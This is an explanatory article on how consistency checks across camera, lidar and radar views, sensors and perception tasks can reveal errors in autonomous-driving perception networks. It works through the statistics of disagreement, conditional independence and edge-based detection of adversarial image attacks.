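# Consistency checks across views, sensors and tasks for detecting perception failures

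## What is a consistency check in machine perception?

Machine perception is the part of a robot, vehicle or camera system that turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as which objects are present, how far away they are and where the road runs. Neural networks trained on many labelled examples now do most of this work, and their wrong outputs often look just like right ones. A consistency check tests whether two or more outputs could all be true of the same scene. Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency*. An object detector reports a ball in one region of an image, while a depth estimator, which predicts the distance to each point, returns a flat surface there. A ball is not flat, so at least one output is wrong.

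The main attraction of the method is that we can reach that conclusion without knowing the right answer, since a car on the road has no labelled answers to compare its outputs with. The car could use the confidence score that a network attaches to each prediction, but Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman (2023) point out in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that this score may itself be unrealistic. A consistency check adds evidence from outside the single output, though that evidence is limited. In the ball example, the check doesn't show whether the detector or the depth estimator failed, and it would have missed the errors if both had been wrong in matching ways.

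### The outputs and their errors

Object detection finds the objects of interest in an image or a 3D scan. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines each detection as a box around the object, a class such as "car" and a confidence between 0 and 1. A 3D box has seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its size and one for the direction it faces. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel a class, such as road or vegetation, and depth estimation assigns every pixel a distance. Tracking links detections in successive video frames so that a car keeps the same identity as it moves.

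Networks do all of this well on scenes that resemble their training data, but they can make errors under distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) mentions training sets with no snow-covered cars, and detectors trained on still photographs but used on video. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one of a kind the training data did not cover. Errors can also come from an adversarial attack, which is a deliberate change to an input or a scene, made to cause a wrong prediction. Sometimes a small change to the pixels is enough to make the network fail with high confidence.

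A check can compare outputs that differ in view, modality or task. A view is an observation of the scene from one camera position, one moment or one vehicle. The left and right cameras of a stereo pair give two views, as do two successive frames from one camera. A modality is a kind of sensing. Cameras record light, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures it with radio waves. A task output is one kind of prediction about the scene. Two networks that compute boxes and a depth map from the same photograph produce two task outputs. Practical checks often combine these differences. The survey by Yatbaz and colleagues gives the example of comparing a detector with a tracker, which involves two tasks and also uses earlier frames.

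### From two outputs to an alarm

Every consistency check has to bring the outputs it compares into one frame of reference, match the parts that describe the same thing, measure how much they differ, and compare that difference with a threshold.

A consistency check must compare outputs in a common frame of reference. A camera detector gives boxes in pixels and a lidar detector gives boxes in metres, so the check must convert one into the other, for instance by projecting the 3D box onto the image. This requires the exact position and orientation of each sensor and the exact time of each measurement. Gammelli and colleagues describe a radar packet that is timestamped 1.000 seconds and arrives at 1.030 seconds. A car approaching at 30 metres per second covers 0.9 metres in that gap, so a check that used the arrival time would find a mismatch although both sensors were right. Sensor alignment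 also deteriorates with use. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of sensor faults, includes vibration that shifts sensors relative to one another and temperature changes that make their calibration drift.

Outputs computed from one image already line up pixel by pixel, but they can be different quantities, such as a depth of 2.3 metres and the label "ball", which can't be compared directly. Someone has to write a rule that connects the two or train a network to predict one from the other, as Zamir and colleagues did.

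The standard measure for matching boxes is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 5 pixels, they share 50 square pixels and together cover 150, so their IoU is 0.33. At a threshold of 0.3 they count as the same object, but at 0.5 they count as two unmatched objects and the check reports a conflict. The choice of threshold is partly convention. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) scored camera and lidar detectors against labelled objects with a threshold of 0.3 on boxes viewed from above, then repeated the analysis at 0.25 and 0.5 to see how much the results depended on the threshold.

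A fixed IoU threshold is also much stricter on small objects. Shifting the box of a half-metre-wide pedestrian half a metre to the side reduces the IoU to zero, while shifting the box of a ten-metre truck the same distance along its length leaves it at 0.90. Other outputs need other measures, such as the difference in metres between two depth estimates or the share of pixels with different classes in two segmentations.

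A check also needs a threshold for the mismatch, above which it flags a frame as faulty. Suppose four correct frames have mismatch scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two faulty frames have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.4 catches both faulty frames but also flags one of the four correct ones, so the false alarm rate, the share of good cases flagged as bad, is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm but misses the faulty frame that scored 0.5.

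Researchers compare checks without choosing a threshold by using the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The six frames above form eight pairs of one faulty and one correct frame, and the faulty frame scores higher in seven, so the AUC is 0.875. Zamir and colleagues report an AUC of 0.95 when using their consistency score to detect images from unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.51 for an earlier detector.

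A check with a good AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. At ten frames a second, a false alarm rate of 5% means a false alarm every two seconds on average, and a car cannot brake that often.

### Checking, fusing and ensembling

Sensor fusion combines data or predictions from several sensors into one estimate. It can include a consistency check, but it can also do without one, and then it may simply average a conflict away. The arithmetic is easy to follow in an example from Gammelli and colleagues. Two sensors measure the same quantity and return readings z₁ and z₂, with random errors of variance σ₁² and σ₂². The best estimate under those assumptions is a weighted average,

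μ = (z₁σ₂² + z₂σ₁²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

and its variance is

σ² = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

The second formula does not include the readings. Suppose one sensor places an obstacle at 20 metres and the other places it at 30, each with a standard error of 1 metre. The fused estimate is 25 metres with a standard error of 0.7 metres. Neither sensor found anything at 25 metres, yet the fused standard error is smaller than either sensor's, and it would be the same if the two had agreed.

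The formulas assume that both sensors are working and differ only by ordinary noise, and a consistency check tests that assumption. One check from the textbook is the normalised innovation squared, which is the squared gap between a new measurement and its predicted value, divided by the variance that the gap should have. With the first reading as the prediction and the second as the measurement, this comes to 10² / (1 + 1) = 50. If the model of the sensors were correct, a value above about 3.8 would occur only one time in twenty. A system that runs this test before fusing would therefore not average the two readings.

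Some designs use the second sensor only for checking. *RACF* (2026), a framework for resilient autonomous cars, measures the distance to an object with a camera-based depth estimate and uses lidar only to decide when to distrust that estimate. A linear formula, fitted beforehand on trustworthy samples, converts the lidar range to the camera's scale, and the system takes the absolute difference between the two distances. If the difference is below a low threshold, the system keeps the camera's distance. If it is above a high threshold, the system uses a repaired distance instead, and in between it blends the two. The developers had found that predicting the camera's depth directly from the lidar range was too unstable to replace the camera's measurement, but lidar was still good enough to trigger a repair. This design assumes that the camera is wrong whenever the two sensors disagree. *Adversarial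 Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a large mismatch between camera and radar can come from a fault in either.

Ensembles are easy to confuse with consistency checks because they also compare several outputs. An ensemble is usually a set of copies of one network, each trained from a different random starting point, or one network run several times with random parts switched off. The spread of the answers is used to measure uncertainty. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore class ensembles with the confidence-based methods and give inconsistency its own category. The copies receive the same input, perform the same task and often share their training data, so the spread mostly reflects how much the answer depends on chance differences in training. If the training data never included an overturned lorry, every copy may miss one. Zamir and colleagues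 instead compare predictions based on different cues in the image, which they expected to capture uncertainty better than retraining one network would.

### Model assertions

Kang and colleagues gave an early general statement of the practice. Programmers have long put assertions into ordinary software, which are short conditions that should always hold and that trigger an alarm if they fail. A model assertion applies this idea to a neural network. It is any function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means there is nothing to report. Their example for a self-driving car is a few lines long and counts the lidar boxes that overlap no camera box. Even this short function involves design choices, since it accepts any overlap, however slight, and doesn't count a car that only the camera detector found.

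In many cases, developers can have software generate the test by specifying an identifier, the attributes that should stay the same for that identifier, and a time T. Kang and colleagues call these generated tests consistency assertions. In television news, the identifier might be a presenter's name and the attribute their hair colour. In traffic video, the test uses T to check that a car does not appear, vanish and reappear within, say, a second, as happens in a detector's output when it misses the car in one frame out of three. This test needs frames that are close together, so the researchers left it out for the driving dataset nuScenes, which is sampled at two frames a second. The appendix to *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* sorts consistency assertions into multi-source (several models, or several human labellers), multi-modal and multi-view. This is close to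 the division into tasks, modalities and views, but it has no separate category for comparisons between different tasks.

To check the alarms, the researchers inspected 50 randomly chosen flagged cases for each assertion by hand. Depending on the assertion, 88% to 100% of the cases contained a real model error. Some of the errors in the traffic video were in boxes at the 94th percentile of confidence, so a monitor that flags low confidence would have missed them. The software can also propose corrections, such as a box for the missing car based on the neighbouring frames. Retraining on such corrections raised the video detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels.

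These are good results for functions of under 60 lines, but they cover only the cases that the assertions flagged. A check that fires once a day and is always right would score 100% on this measure even if it missed nearly every error. The lidar-camera assertion scored 98% because one of its fifty flagged cases contained no model error. In principle, a conflict between the two sensors' boxes means that at least one box is wrong, but this inference depends on aligning and matching the boxes correctly.

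Consistency checks rely on a claim by Zamir and colleagues that "usually correct predictions are consistent while mistakes are inconsistent". The claim was about networks trained to agree with one another on familiar images, and it is an empirical pattern with exceptions in both directions. Correct outputs can conflict, for instance when a pillar hides a cyclist from the camera but not from a lidar on the roof. Wrong outputs can also agree, most often because both miss the same object. On nuScenes, Cao and colleagues found that 31.0% of the labelled objects were detected by exactly one of their two detectors and 31.2% by neither, mostly at longer range. Comparing the two detectors could expose a miss in the first group but not in the second, where neither produced a detection to compare.

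## Why should mistakes disagree more often than correct answers?

Mistakes disagree more often than correct answers because a scene has many false descriptions but only one true one. Suppose two classifiers look at the same object and each picks one of ten labels, only one of which is correct. If both are right, they give the same label. If exactly one is wrong, they differ. If both are wrong, each has picked one of the nine wrong labels, and they will usually pick different ones unless something pushes them towards the same mistake.

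This argument applies only if we judge both classifiers by what is in the street, rather than by what each sensor can detect. If a pillar hides a cyclist from a camera, the classifier's output may be correct for the camera's image but wrong for the street.

### What disagreement proves

Call the classifiers A and B, and let e_A and e_B be their error rates. On every input where they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The share of inputs on which they disagree, d, therefore cannot exceed the two error rates added together:

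d ≤ e_A + e_B

The larger of the two error rates is then at least d/2. If A and B disagree on 8% of frames, their error rates add up to at least 8%, so at least one of them errs on 4% or more. This bound requires no labels or assumptions about the training data, the weather or an attacker. A similar bound applies to measured quantities. If one sensor places an obstacle at 20 metres and another places it at 30, their errors add up to at least 10 metres, so at least one of them is off by 5 metres or more.

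Models can be wrong without disagreeing. Two copies of the same network never disagree, whatever their error rate. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) illustrates this with two experts taking a test. If they disagree, they cannot both have a perfect score, but if they agree on everything, their scores are equal and could be anything, including zero.

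Even when disagreement proves that there are errors, it may not show how severe they are. In one of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples, a group of human graders and the language model GPT-4 each judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie. The humans used these three labels 5, 10 and 10 times, and GPT-4 used them 4, 18 and 3 times. They must therefore have disagreed on at least 8 pairs, and at least one of them was wrong each time. Corrada-Emmanuel uses a fuller analysis of the same totals to show that at least one of the two must have scored below about 46% on at least one label. That bound was correct, but GPT-4's actual accuracy on ties, measured against human experts, was much lower, at about 14%.

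An error in this sense need not be a malfunction either. Liang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data*, point out that even the best possible classifiers for two modalities can disagree, because each modality contains information that the other lacks. One of their examples is sarcasm, where the words suggest one thing and the tone of voice another, and this contradiction is often the clue that the speaker is being sarcastic.

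### How many errors does a comparison catch?

The second half of the argument, that wrong answers usually differ, depends on probabilities. Suppose A and B each err on 5% of inputs and spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong labels. Suppose also that B is no more likely to err on inputs where A errs than on other inputs.

Out of 100,000 inputs, both classifiers are right on 90,250 (0.95 × 0.95) and both are wrong on 250 (0.05 × 0.05). They pick the same wrong label on one ninth of those 250, or about 28. They therefore agree on 90,278 inputs and are wrong on only 0.03% of those, so an answer they agree on is about 160 times less likely to be wrong than an answer from A alone. A makes 5,000 errors in total, and the comparison flags all but 28 of them, or 99.4%.

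Now suppose that each classifier still makes 5,000 errors on the 100,000 inputs, but that on 1,000 inputs a common cause leads both to the same wrong label. Each classifier's other 4,000 errors fall independently among the remaining 99,000 inputs, where A and B pick the same wrong label about 18 times. The two classifiers then agree on about 92,180 inputs and are wrong on about 1,018 of them, or 1.1%, and comparing them flags only 80% of A's errors.

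A shared cause that affects one input in a hundred has made the agreed answers 36 times as likely to be wrong. Without labels, the system would appear to have improved, because A and B now disagree on 7.8% of inputs instead of 9.7%.

A yes-or-no question, such as "is an object there?", has only one wrong answer, so A and B always agree when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 250 inputs and agree on 90,500, including those 250. About 0.28% of the agreed answers are therefore wrong, nine times the figure for ten labels. The comparison flags 95% of A's errors.

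| Question and errors | Agreed answers that are wrong | A's errors that the comparison flags |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labels, independent errors | 0.03% | 99.4% |
| Ten labels, same mistake on 1% of inputs | 1.1% | 80% |
| Yes or no, independent errors | 0.28% | 95% |
| Yes or no, same mistake on 1% of inputs | 1.3% | 77% |

Adding labels makes two classifiers' mistakes much more likely to disagree if their errors are independent. It helps little if the errors have a common cause, because both classifiers then tend to choose the same wrong label.

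### Why missed objects are harder to expose

A detector that reports a nonexistent object must give it a position, a size and a class. Two detectors rarely produce matching false boxes in the same place, so comparing their outputs usually exposes these errors. If both detectors miss the same object, neither outputs anything there, so their outputs agree. Misses therefore behave like the yes-or-no case, while wrong classes behave more like the case with ten labels.

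The 95% figure is also optimistic because it assumes that B rarely errs. If the errors are independent, the share of A's misses that the check won't catch equals B's miss rate on the same objects. If B misses 40% of distant pedestrians, the check won't catch 40% of the distant pedestrians that A misses.

Comparing two detectors catches fewer mistakes when some objects are harder for both to detect. Suppose half of all pedestrians are near and half are distant, and each detector misses 5% of the near ones and 35% of the distant ones, or 20% overall. If their misses were independent overall, both detectors would miss 4% of pedestrians. If their misses are instead independent within each distance group, both miss 0.25% of the near pedestrians and 12.25% of the distant ones, which averages to 6.25%. Distance alone causes this extra overlap, as the detectors share no components or training data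 in this example. The comparison therefore flags 69% of each detector's misses instead of 80%.

### Conditional independence

The assumption that failed for the pedestrians is called conditional independence. Medical statisticians make the same assumption when they compare imperfect tests for a disease. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, define it to mean that once we know whether a person is infected, the result of one test gives no information about the result of another. Before we know that, the results should be strongly related, since both tests respond to the same infection. Similarly, the outputs of two good pedestrian detectors should match most of the time, but conditional independence requires that, among real pedestrians, a miss by A makes a miss by B no more likely.

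Keddie and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the independence assumption. Severe cases are often easier for every test to detect, just as near pedestrians are easier for every detector than distant ones. Tests that work by the same mechanism also tend to fail on the same people, as would two perception outputs that share a backbone, the part of a neural network that turns an image into features. The nuScenes figures from Cao and colleagues show that their camera and lidar detectors did not miss objects independently across the whole dataset. The two miss rates add up to 93.4%, so independent misses would have coincided on at most 21.8% of objects, but they coincided on 31.2%.

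### A bound from two classifiers

When conditional independence does hold, agreement is evidence of accuracy. A and B are then connected only through the true label, so if they agree across many different labels, both must depend on that label. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) proves this formally, to explain why pushing two classifiers to agree should make them accurate. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) describes co-training as a method that trains two classifiers separately on two views of the data, each of which would be enough to find the label. For a web page, the views could be the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. The classifiers then learn from unlabelled examples by using each other's predictions.

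Take all inputs on which B outputs a particular label, say "pedestrian", and let d_i be the share of them on which A outputs something else. Given enough unlabelled data, and leaving out inputs on which A gives no answer, the theorem guarantees that A's error rate on real pedestrians is at most

d_i / (1 − 2d_i)

provided that d_i is below one half for every label. With limited data the bound is looser, by a margin that shrinks as B outputs the label more often and grows with the complexity of the classifiers.

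In the yes-or-no example, with independent errors and both answers equally common, d_i is 9.5%. The bound is then 11.7%, a little over twice the true error rate of 5%. The bound loosens quickly as d_i grows, and when d_i reaches one third, the bound is 100%, which makes it useless.

The words "for every label" matter because two broken detectors that output "no obstacle" on every frame would always agree. They would also satisfy conditional independence, since an output that never changes gives no information. The theorem does not cover them because B never outputs "obstacle", so d_i cannot be calculated for that label. In practice, agreement on an empty road is weak evidence unless both detectors also find the same obstacles elsewhere.

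The guarantee also doesn't establish which label belongs to which class. If both classifiers consistently call cars lorries and lorries cars, they agree perfectly and separate the two classes correctly, but with the names swapped. Detecting the swap requires labelled data, though a few examples can be enough.

The larger difficulty is that the independence assumption is, as Dasgupta and colleagues write, "at best only approximately true in practice". They suggest allowing a small amount of dependence as future work. If A and B are copies of one network, every d_i is zero, so the bound is also zero, however many errors the network makes.

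### Why three views can succeed where two fail

If three classifiers make errors that are independent given the truth, we can calculate their error rates rather than only bound them.

The simplest version uses a yes-or-no question and assumes that each classifier errs equally often on both answers. Rescale each accuracy to a = 1 − 2e, so that a perfect classifier has a = 1 and a coin toss has a = 0. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, and working this out gives

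1 − 2d_AB = a_A × a_B

The left side can be measured without labels, because it is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement. The right side has two unknowns, so we cannot determine them from one pair of classifiers. If A and B disagree on 9.5% of inputs, each may err on 5%, or A may make no errors while B errs on 9.5%.

A third classifier, C, adds one unknown and two equations. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use this to estimate the accuracy of automatic labelling rules. Multiplying the equations for A with B and A with C, and dividing by the one for B with C, leaves

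a_A² = (1 − 2d_AB)(1 − 2d_AC) / (1 − 2d_BC)

Suppose A and B disagree on 14% of inputs, A and C on 23%, and B and C on 26%. The three observable terms are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, so a_A² is 0.81, a_A is 0.9 and A's error rate is 5%. The same calculation gives 10% for B and 20% for C, all without any labelled inputs.

The square root leaves one ambiguity, since −0.9 squared is also 0.81. Error rates of 95%, 90% and 80% would produce the same disagreements. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) resolves this by assuming that more than half of the classifiers do better than chance. It also drops the requirement that a classifier have the same error rate on both answers, and recovers each classifier's sensitivity (its accuracy when the true answer is yes), its specificity (its accuracy when the true answer is no) and how often each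 answer is true.

These methods need at least three classifiers because two give fewer equations than unknowns. *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence* (2011) does the count for two tests. The frequencies of the four possible pairs of results add up to one, which leaves three independent equations. There are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of people infected. Three tests have eight possible combinations of results, which give seven equations for seven unknowns.

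Two tests can sometimes be enough if there are two populations. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* (2025) explains that the infection must be more common in one population than in the other, and that each test must be equally accurate in both. This gives six equations for six unknowns. For a car, the two populations might be city streets, where pedestrians are common, and motorways, where they are rare. But a detector would have to perform equally well in both, which is hard to assume when the concern is that its performance changes with the conditions.

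Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extend the three-view method to any number of labels and to networks that give scores instead of a single answer. They assume that the input splits into three parts that are independent given the label, and that the loss, the penalty for a bad prediction, is a sum of one term for each part plus a term that does not depend on the label. For classifiers that output one label each, the probability of seeing labels a, b and c together is

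P(a, b, c) = Σ_j π_j × M₁(a, j) × M₂(b, j) × M₃(c, j)

Here π_j is how often j is the true label, and M₁(a, j) is the probability that the first classifier outputs a when the truth is j. The left side comes from unlabelled data. Tensor decomposition then finds the π and M values that fit it, and these contain every error rate. With only two views, many sets of values fit the data equally well, so the exact error cannot be determined. Steinhardt and Liang expected an upper bound to still be possible for their wider class of losses, but left this as an open question.

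Their theorem doesn't require the new data to resemble the training data, so it is useful under distribution shift. The size of the network doesn't matter either. More samples are needed when a label is rare or when the views barely distinguish two labels, and halving the error of the estimate takes about four times as much data. Because the result is an average over many inputs, it could show that a detector has deteriorated over a week in the snow, but not whether the detector is wrong on the current frame.

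Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They built each test image from three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, so that the three views would be independent given the digit. As they dimmed the images to make them less like the training data, the estimated loss stayed close to the true loss. Because the independence was built in, the experiment supports the calculation but is no evidence that three sensors on a car would satisfy the assumption.

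### What dependence does to the estimate

Suppose A, B and C all err on 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, each pair disagrees on 18% of inputs, and the formula correctly returns 10% for all three. Now suppose A and B share a weakness and are both wrong on 6% of inputs instead of 1%. They then disagree on only 8%, while each still disagrees with C on 18%.

The formula now gives an error rate of 4.2% for A and B, which share a weakness, and 15.1% for C, which is independent. The estimate for A and B is less than half their true rate, while the estimate for C is considerably too high. If A and B shared every error, the estimates would be 0% for them and 18% for C. On a car with two camera-based detectors and one lidar detector, this method could rate the lidar detector worst, even though it is the only one that does not share the cameras' mistakes.

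More data doesn't correct this, because the disagreement rates are already accurate and the error comes from the assumption. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* that ignoring dependencies leaves a lasting bias in accuracies estimated without labels. Their bound on this bias grows with the number of dependent pairs and shrinks with the number of sources. With labelled examples, we can avoid the bias by counting each classifier's errors directly.

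Chen and colleagues also offer a correction for systems with many sources. They estimate each source's accuracy from every group of three and take the median, which works if most groups contain no dependent pair. On a real labelling task, this raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, from 64.81 to 68.12, compared with 71.79 when they used labels. The correction can't help a system with only three detectors, because they form a single group.

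A model of the dependence could replace the assumption of independence, but estimating the accuracy of three yes-or-no classifiers under independence already uses all seven equations. Adding a fourth classifier doesn't necessarily reveal which pair is dependent. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests in which tests 1 and 2 tended to err together on infected people. They tried 504 combinations of accuracy, sample size and other settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. When they assumed independence, they typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests, with a median error of 9.4 percentage points. Standard statistical checks identified the dependent pair in only 10% to 12% of the datasets, and wrongly identified tests 3 and 4 as dependent in 50%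 to 65%.

Prior knowledge of how the tests work is therefore a better guide than the fit of the model. Steinhardt and Liang propose using it to divide labels into subclasses, such as the different ways of writing a 4, and requiring independence only within each subclass. In the pedestrian example, the subclasses could be "near pedestrian" and "distant pedestrian". This works only if each view has identifiable features that distinguish the subclasses, and if no other shared cause of error remains within them. Keddie and colleagues lost little precision by allowing for dependence in simulations of five tests, so they recommend doing so even when researchers are unsure that dependence exists. Five yes-or-no tests provide 31 equations, which leaves room for the extra unknowns that dependence adds, but a single camera, lidar and radar provide too few.

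## What does comparing different tasks on one image reveal?

Comparing different tasks on one image requires no second sensor. But the assumption of independent errors is weakest here, since a blurred or tampered image affects every network that uses it. The comparison therefore works only if such a problem damages the networks' outputs in different ways.

### Two routes to the same answer

A surface normal is the direction that a surface faces at a given pixel. A system can compute normals from depth, because depth changes across the image differently on a floor than on a wall. One network can therefore predict normals directly from the image while another predicts depth, which the system converts into normals. If both networks are right, the two sets of normals match. Zamir and colleagues extend this idea to any set of related tasks and call it inference-path invariance, meaning that the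 result should be the same whichever intermediate task the system goes through.

Depth can be converted to surface normals with a formula. *M2H* (2025), which describes a network that performs several tasks on one camera image, takes the depth differences dx and dy between neighbouring pixels and scales the vector (−dx, −dy, 1) to length one. Zamir and colleagues instead used a trained network for every conversion.

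They then used the mismatch between routes as part of the training. Let x be the image, D(x) the predicted depth, N(x) the directly predicted normals and g the conversion from depth to normals. If d and n are the correct depth and normals, the triangle loss is

L = |D(x) − d| + |g(D(x)) − N(x)| + |N(x) − n|

The outer terms are the ordinary errors of the two networks, and the middle term is the mismatch between the two routes.

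This version is expensive to use. Both networks must train together, every image needs both kinds of label, and the conversion must be accurate. Zamir and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with an upper bound that has the same minimum and trains the depth network alone:

L = |D(x) − d| + |g(D(x)) − g(d)|

Here the same network converts both the predicted depth and the correct depth to normals. Suppose that network wrongly tilts every normal by 5 degrees. If the loss compared its output with the correct normals, even a perfect depth map would have a nonzero loss. In this version both sets of converted normals have the same tilt, so a perfect depth map has a loss of zero. The same method works for longer paths, and the researchers used paths of up to three steps.

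### Consistency energy

The mismatch between routes is also useful after training, because measuring it requires no labels. For one image and one target task, such as normals, the system converts the prediction for each other task i into normals and measures the distance m_i from the direct prediction. The consistency energy is the average of these distances after standardising each one:

E = (1/K) × Σ (m_i − μ_i) / σ_i

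K is the number of other tasks, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of that mismatch over the dataset.

Standardising matters because some routes are always less accurate than others. Suppose the normals obtained from depth usually differ from the direct prediction by 6 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2, while those obtained from texture edges differ by 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 5. On a new image the mismatches are 10 and 25 degrees. The depth mismatch is two standard deviations above its usual value and the edge mismatch is one standard deviation above, so the energy, which is the average of these two scores, is 1.5. A plain average of the mismatches in degrees would give more weight to the edge route, although its mismatch is less unusual.

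Zamir and colleagues trained their networks on Taskonomy, a dataset of about 4 million indoor images. On its test images, the energy had a correlation of 0.67 with the true error, so it accounts for about 45% (0.67²) of the variation in error. This is enough to rank predictions by how suspicious they are, but the energy is still misleading for many individual predictions.

The energy also rose on unfamiliar images. The AUC of 0.95 mentioned earlier is for images of outdoor streets and frames from the video game Doom. Zamir and colleagues' abstract on the conference website gives 0.99, but the abstract and results in the paper itself both give 0.95. Either figure comes from an easy test, since streets and video games look very different from living rooms. The researchers also blurred indoor images by increasing amounts, which is closer to what happens to a dirty camera. The energy rose with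 the blur, in a pattern similar to that of the true error.

The proposed explanation is that training makes all the routes agree on familiar images, while each route fails in its own way on unfamiliar ones. Training for consistency also reduced the error on the new images, by about 16% on Doom and 6% on streets compared with separately trained networks. Most of the error remained, so a check still had plenty to detect.

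### Do networks become consistent by themselves?

Zamir and colleagues found that a multi-task network's outputs aren't automatically consistent, even though it computes them from one backbone. An ordinary multi-task network and a set of independently trained networks both finished training with much higher consistency energy than the networks trained with the extra loss terms. *TriangleNet* (2022), which uses edge detection to improve segmentation, cites three other studies that made the same observation about multi-task networks. Developers still add explicit loss terms to make the outputs consistent. *M2H* has one that aligns normals with depth and another that aligns detected edges with the borders in the segmentation.

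More recent networks are still far from consistent. *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (Sun, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared normals computed from predicted depth with normals predicted directly, using indoor scans. The average angle between the two was 23.9 degrees for separate specialist networks and 36.0 degrees for a fixed shared backbone with output layers trained separately for each task. The paper's own network, UniD, trains one backbone to reproduce the internal representations of all the specialists, and its average angle was 22.6 degrees. A shared backbone can therefore make outputs more or less consistent than separate networks, depending on how it is trained.

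Even 22.6 degrees is a large mismatch, given that UniD's directly predicted normals were only 14.6 degrees from the correct ones on average. Much of it probably comes from converting depth to normals, which depends on tiny differences in depth. Suppose neighbouring pixels show points 5 millimetres apart on a wall 3 metres away. If their predicted depths differ by 2 millimetres when they should be equal, the computed normal tilts by 22 degrees, so a depth map accurate to within 0.1% can still appear to contradict the predicted normals.

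Other pairs of tasks are easier to compare. Sun and colleagues also found that 98.3% of the pixels UniD labelled as part of a human body lay inside the region it labelled as a person. Each pair of tasks therefore needs its own threshold, based on how much correct or nearly correct outputs usually differ.

### Comparing edges

Zamir and colleagues left open whether consistency would help against adversarial attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022) built a check for such attacks from a network that predicts depth and segmentation with a shared backbone. The outline of a parked car, for example, should normally appear as a change of colour in the image, a jump in the depth map and a change of class in the segmentation map. The check extracts the edges from all three and compares each pair using structural similarity,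 which is computed over small patches and equals 1 for identical images. It flags the image if at least two of the three similarity scores fall below their thresholds. The researchers set these thresholds so that the check would wrongly flag 5% of clean images.

Edges don't match perfectly even when the network works well, because a shadow creates an edge in the image but not in the depth map or segmentation. On clean street images from the KITTI dataset, the average similarity was 0.21 between image and segmentation, 0.36 between image and depth, and 0.44 between segmentation and depth. The check therefore tests for a drop below these values.

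To make a drop in edge consistency easier to notice, Klingner and colleagues added a term for it to the training. Applying the term only to the image and the depth map raised the similarity between those two from 0.34 to 0.52, but lowered the similarity between segmentation and depth from 0.41 to 0.24. Their final version applies a weaker term to all three pairs of image, depth map and segmentation. On Cityscapes, another dataset of street images, this raised the average detection rate across six attack strengths from 70% to 75%.

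The attacks in that comparison used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once in the direction that increases the network's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is usually stronger because it takes many small steps while keeping the total change within a limit. The researchers also tested random noise. The table gives the percentage of altered images that the check flagged at each strength, where strength is the typical change per pixel.

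| Images and alteration | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, PGD attack | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 | 91 |
| KITTI, random noise | 6 | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, PGD attack | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Cityscapes, random noise | 11 | 49 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The check flags 5% of clean images, so a detection rate of 5% or 6% means that it does not detect the attack. This gap is serious because Klingner and colleagues found that PGD at strength 4 or below could badly damage the outputs. They suggest using more robust training against weak attacks and the check against strong ones. The check also flagged random noise about as often as attacks, or more often, so an alarm doesn't show that anyone has tampered with the image.

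Adding the second task improved detection only slightly. On Cityscapes, the full check detected 75% of attacked images on average, compared with 73% for a version that compared only the depth edges with the image edges and 67% for a version that used only the segmentation and the image. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from comparing an output with the image, which a single-task network can also do.

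Klingner and colleagues then gave the attacker full access to the network and knowledge of the check. The attacker tried to increase the depth and segmentation errors while keeping the edges consistent, but this made almost no difference to the detection rate. On KITTI at strength 8, the check flagged 71% of images when the attacker used PGD against only the segmentation, 74% when the attacker targeted both tasks, and 77% when the attacker also tried to pass the check. The researchers think the attacker's goals conflict, because it is hard to make the outputs badly wrong while their edges still follow the image.

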